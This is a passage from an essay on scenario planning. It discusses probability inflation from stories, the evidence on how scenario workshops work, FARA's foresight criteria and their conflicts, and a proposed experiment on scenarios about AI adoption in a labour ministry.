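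Suppose an official gives a 50% chance that claims departments will stay the same size until 2030, 35% that they will shrink slowly and 15% that they will close. She then reads a convincing story about each outcome and raises her figures to 55%, 50% and 30%, which add up to 135%. She can divide each figure by 1.35 to bring the total back to 100%, which gives 41%, 37% and 22%. Her estimate for closure has still risen from 15% to 22%, although she has learned no new facts.

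People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Schoemaker sees a use for this error, because it means a detailed story can persuade a manager who is sure that nothing will change to take another future seriously. The error then offsets the manager's overconfidence. But this helps only people who were overconfident to begin with, and someone who already gave each future a reasonable chance may end up further from the truth.

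This is a serious argument against adding mechanisms carelessly. A mechanism makes a future easier to imagine, and so may make it seem more likely than it is. But unlike descriptive details such as empty desks, a mechanism has conditions that readers can check. If managers in a scenario stop hiring because AI costs less than a recruit, an official can look up both costs and judge the scenario less likely if AI is still more expensive.

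She can also protect herself by writing down probabilities for the full list of outcomes before she reads any stories. If she changes one afterwards, she should be able to name the fact that changed her mind. Training may help too. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament that trained some participants to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of all options add up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and he considers it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked.

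### The black box

Even if a workshop improves decisions, the reason is hard to establish. The participants have read a story, learned new facts, argued with colleagues and spent a day away from their usual work, and their director may have told them that the workshop matters. Researchers usually observe what goes into this process and what comes out, but not which part produced the benefit, which is known as the *black box* problem.

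Frith and Tapinos use the example of security cameras in a car park to show why it matters how an intervention works. Cameras might reduce theft because thieves fear being caught, or because they remind drivers to lock their cars. If they work by reminding drivers, a cheap sign might do as well. Similarly, if scenario workshops help mainly by getting departments to talk to each other, a ministry could arrange those conversations without spending months writing scenarios.

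Frith and Tapinos used *realist synthesis*, a way of reviewing evidence to find what produces a result, for whom and under what conditions. They identified 15 possible processes, including conversation, contrast between scenarios, memorable stories, and the presence of outsiders with unusual views. They call these "mechanisms", meaning changes in how participants think, whereas a mechanism of change operates in the world that a scenario describes. They also listed eight conditions that help, such as support from leaders and enough time. They could not name a set of components that every exercise needs.

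Some of their evidence comes from three workshops that Frith ran for the English health service. He designed them with an early version of the theory in mind, and participants reported on changes in their own thinking, so this evidence is better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. It does raise doubts about two common beliefs. In one workshop that used a two-by-two matrix, participants said they would rather have worked forward from the present than backward from an imaginary future. Another group used a consultancy's scenarios and did not think writing their own would have been more valuable, although they had nothing to compare the experience with.

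According to the online overview *Scenario planning*, Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell, found that the main benefit came from the decision-making that followed the scenarios rather than from the scenarios themselves. If he was right, a plain description of 2030 might be as useful as an elaborate history of the years leading up to it, provided that managers then discussed what to do about it.

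Failures can help explain how scenario work operates. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright ran an exercise for a company's senior managers that did not bring the expected benefits. They blamed the chief executive's behaviour and her relationship with her team, which they said "militated against our best efforts". Frith and Tapinos cite the case as evidence that people need to feel safe enough to speak freely. It also shows that good scenarios may achieve nothing in the wrong setting. But consultants have a reason to blame the client when their own method fails, and one case can't show whether a different method would have worked better with the same people.

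The labour ministry could face a milder version of this problem. If the minister has already promised a small retraining fund, officials may hesitate to say that the fund fails in two of the three scenarios. It would help if they scored the options anonymously before the discussion.

In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues call for more controlled experiments, which let researchers change one part of the process at a time. In a reply to comments on that paper, Derbyshire and colleagues said they had run three such experiments on scenario planning and would report them separately. Laboratory experiments can't easily reproduce conditions such as managers' fear of their chief executive, so researchers will need field studies as well.

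### Six criteria and how to check them

Planners lack good evidence on what makes scenarios work, so they mostly judge a scenario by its qualities. The table lists the usual criteria and a practical check for each.

| Criterion | A way to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Ask people from different fields which step they find hardest to believe, and why | An assumption that all of them share |
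| Internal consistency | Judge whether each pair of conditions can coexist | Conditions that conflict only when a third is present |
| Diversity | See whether the best plan changes from one scenario to another | Differences that matter to another department |
| Relevance | Ask what decision might change after reading it | Problems nobody has yet made a decision about |
| Transparency | Give an outsider the assumptions and see whether they lead to the same scenario | Assumptions that are clearly recorded but wrong |
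| Surprise | Have users write down what they expect, then compare | Novelty that makes no difference to the plan |

A scenario that leaves out causes could pass all these checks, but it would be harder to examine. People can't easily name the least believable step if the scenario has no steps, and an outsider can't trace how low AI adoption came about if the only explanation is a score.

Some organisations judge how a scenario exercise is run as well as the scenarios it produces. FARA's *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), a guide written with the Foresight4Food initiative and the University of Oxford, sets out nine criteria. They include sound methods, transparency, adequate funding, links to institutions and the involvement of people planners usually leave out.

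One of FARA's examples comes from Koutiala, a farming district in Mali. Farmers, village leaders, researchers and officials used drawings and imaginary newspaper headlines to build four scenarios about access to land and water, with names such as "Village of Happiness" and "Village in Distress". People who couldn't read could still take part. Including more people can also improve the scenarios, since a farmer may know which wells fail first, just as a claims clerk may know which cases the software gets wrong.

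A project in West Africa made stories from regional workshops more transparent by turning them into figures for economic models, such as crop yield growth and changes in land use. FARA notes that this forces planners to state their assumptions precisely. If a story says that "farming improves", for example, they have to specify by how much.

### When the criteria conflict

Of the qualities that make a scenario good, plausibility and surprise conflict most often. People judge plausibility by what they have seen, so a group that removes everything it finds implausible may remove the sudden changes that would most damage its plans. Frith and Tapinos quote Hodgkinson and a colleague, who want scenarios plausible enough for managers to engage with and challenging enough to test their assumptions. This is sensible, but it gives no rule for handling a scenario that managers reject because it challenges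 them.

Assigning probabilities doesn't resolve the conflict. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that the team estimated in November. A planner who excluded every possibility below 5% would have missed it. But no set of scenarios can include everything with a 4% chance, and most of those possibilities won't happen. It makes more sense to include an unlikely future when the plan would fail badly in it and there is a credible account of how it could happen.

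Stating the mechanism helps here because ordinary causes can produce a surprising outcome. The insurer in the earlier example suddenly had too many clerks only because cars became safer, software improved and more claims were settled automatically. Managers who would dismiss a prediction of mass redundancies could examine those three trends and find none of them strange. FARA also asks for shocks with little historical precedent, such as pandemics or major trade wars. For those, planners may have to accept an unfamiliar cause and focus on whether its effects follow.

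Requiring scenarios to be consistent can also make them less diverse. Governments often pursue conflicting policies. For example, one ministry might pay insurers to train clerks while tax rules reward the same insurers for replacing them. A strict consistency check could rule this combination out, although it might last for years and would be important to plan for. Planners should therefore distinguish conditions that can't coexist from those that only create a conflict, and ask who would have to give way when there is one.

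Selecting scenarios for relevance can also make the set too narrow. If the ministry includes only scenarios that affect its retraining fund, it will overlook graduates who never find a first job, because the fund was never meant for them.

FARA rejects one further criterion, predictive accuracy, saying that evaluation should never focus on it because the future is unknowable. It is right that a scenario doesn't fail merely because a different future arrives. But planners can still check a scenario's mechanism against what happened, provided the scenario states one. If cheap AI stops insurers from hiring in a scenario, but real insurers keep hiring after AI becomes cheap, the ministry should revise that mechanism before using it again.

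### What researchers report

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing studies that used scenarios. In 22 of them, the main aim was to find out what people need or value. In ten it was to anticipate threats, and in another ten it was to provoke ethical reflection. In the remaining 17, researchers helped marginalised groups imagine technological futures or explored reactions to new devices.

People without professional expertise wrote or evaluated scenarios in 64% of the 59 studies in the review, but they controlled the whole process in only five. In 21 studies researchers merely consulted participants, and experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of those. Language models wrote the scenarios in two studies.

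Barnett and colleagues do not rate the scenarios' quality or report how many explained what caused the changes they described. Their review also can't show whether the method worked, because much of the evidence it quotes is researchers' and participants' opinions of the method. In one study on foreseeing harms from AI, for example, a participant praised the scenarios for being specific and said that clients hated how abstract other ethics tools were. Being specific is an advantage if it gets clients to take part, but the participant's praise doesn't show that they foresaw more harms.

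FARA lists "mechanisms of change" among the things a foresight process must bring together, between its activities and its outcomes. The phrase seems to refer to how the exercise will influence food systems, not to what drives events inside a scenario.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared scenarios that state what drives change with scenarios that leave it out, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a scenario should state it.

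The indirect evidence is thin. Phadnis and colleagues suspect that scenarios influence experienced executives only if they give strong arguments about why and how events unfold, but they didn't test this. Frith and Tapinos cite an exercise at a drinks manufacturer in which participants gained new insights once they began to link causes they had thought irrelevant, but nobody ran the same exercise without the links.

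Researchers could run the test, because they have already varied scenarios in comparable ways. In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner gave 64 professional planners scenarios written either as possible futures or as if the events had already happened. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts.

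An experiment for the labour ministry could start from low AI adoption in 2030. One group of officials would read only a description of that outcome. A second would also read that unreliable systems had caused it, and a third that unreliable systems and organised resistance had both caused it. The three texts should be equally long, since detail alone can persuade. All the officials would then learn that AI now makes half as many mistakes but that strikes are spreading, and would choose between paying for more tests and guaranteeing clerks' jobs. They would also give probabilities before and after reading, to show whether the explanations had inflated them.

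If half of the first group chose the better policy and a stated mechanism raised that share to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes 510 officials across the three groups, about twice as many people as Meissner and Wulf had. The second group might do worse than the first, because officials who had read only about unreliable systems might keep paying for tests while the clerks were on strike.
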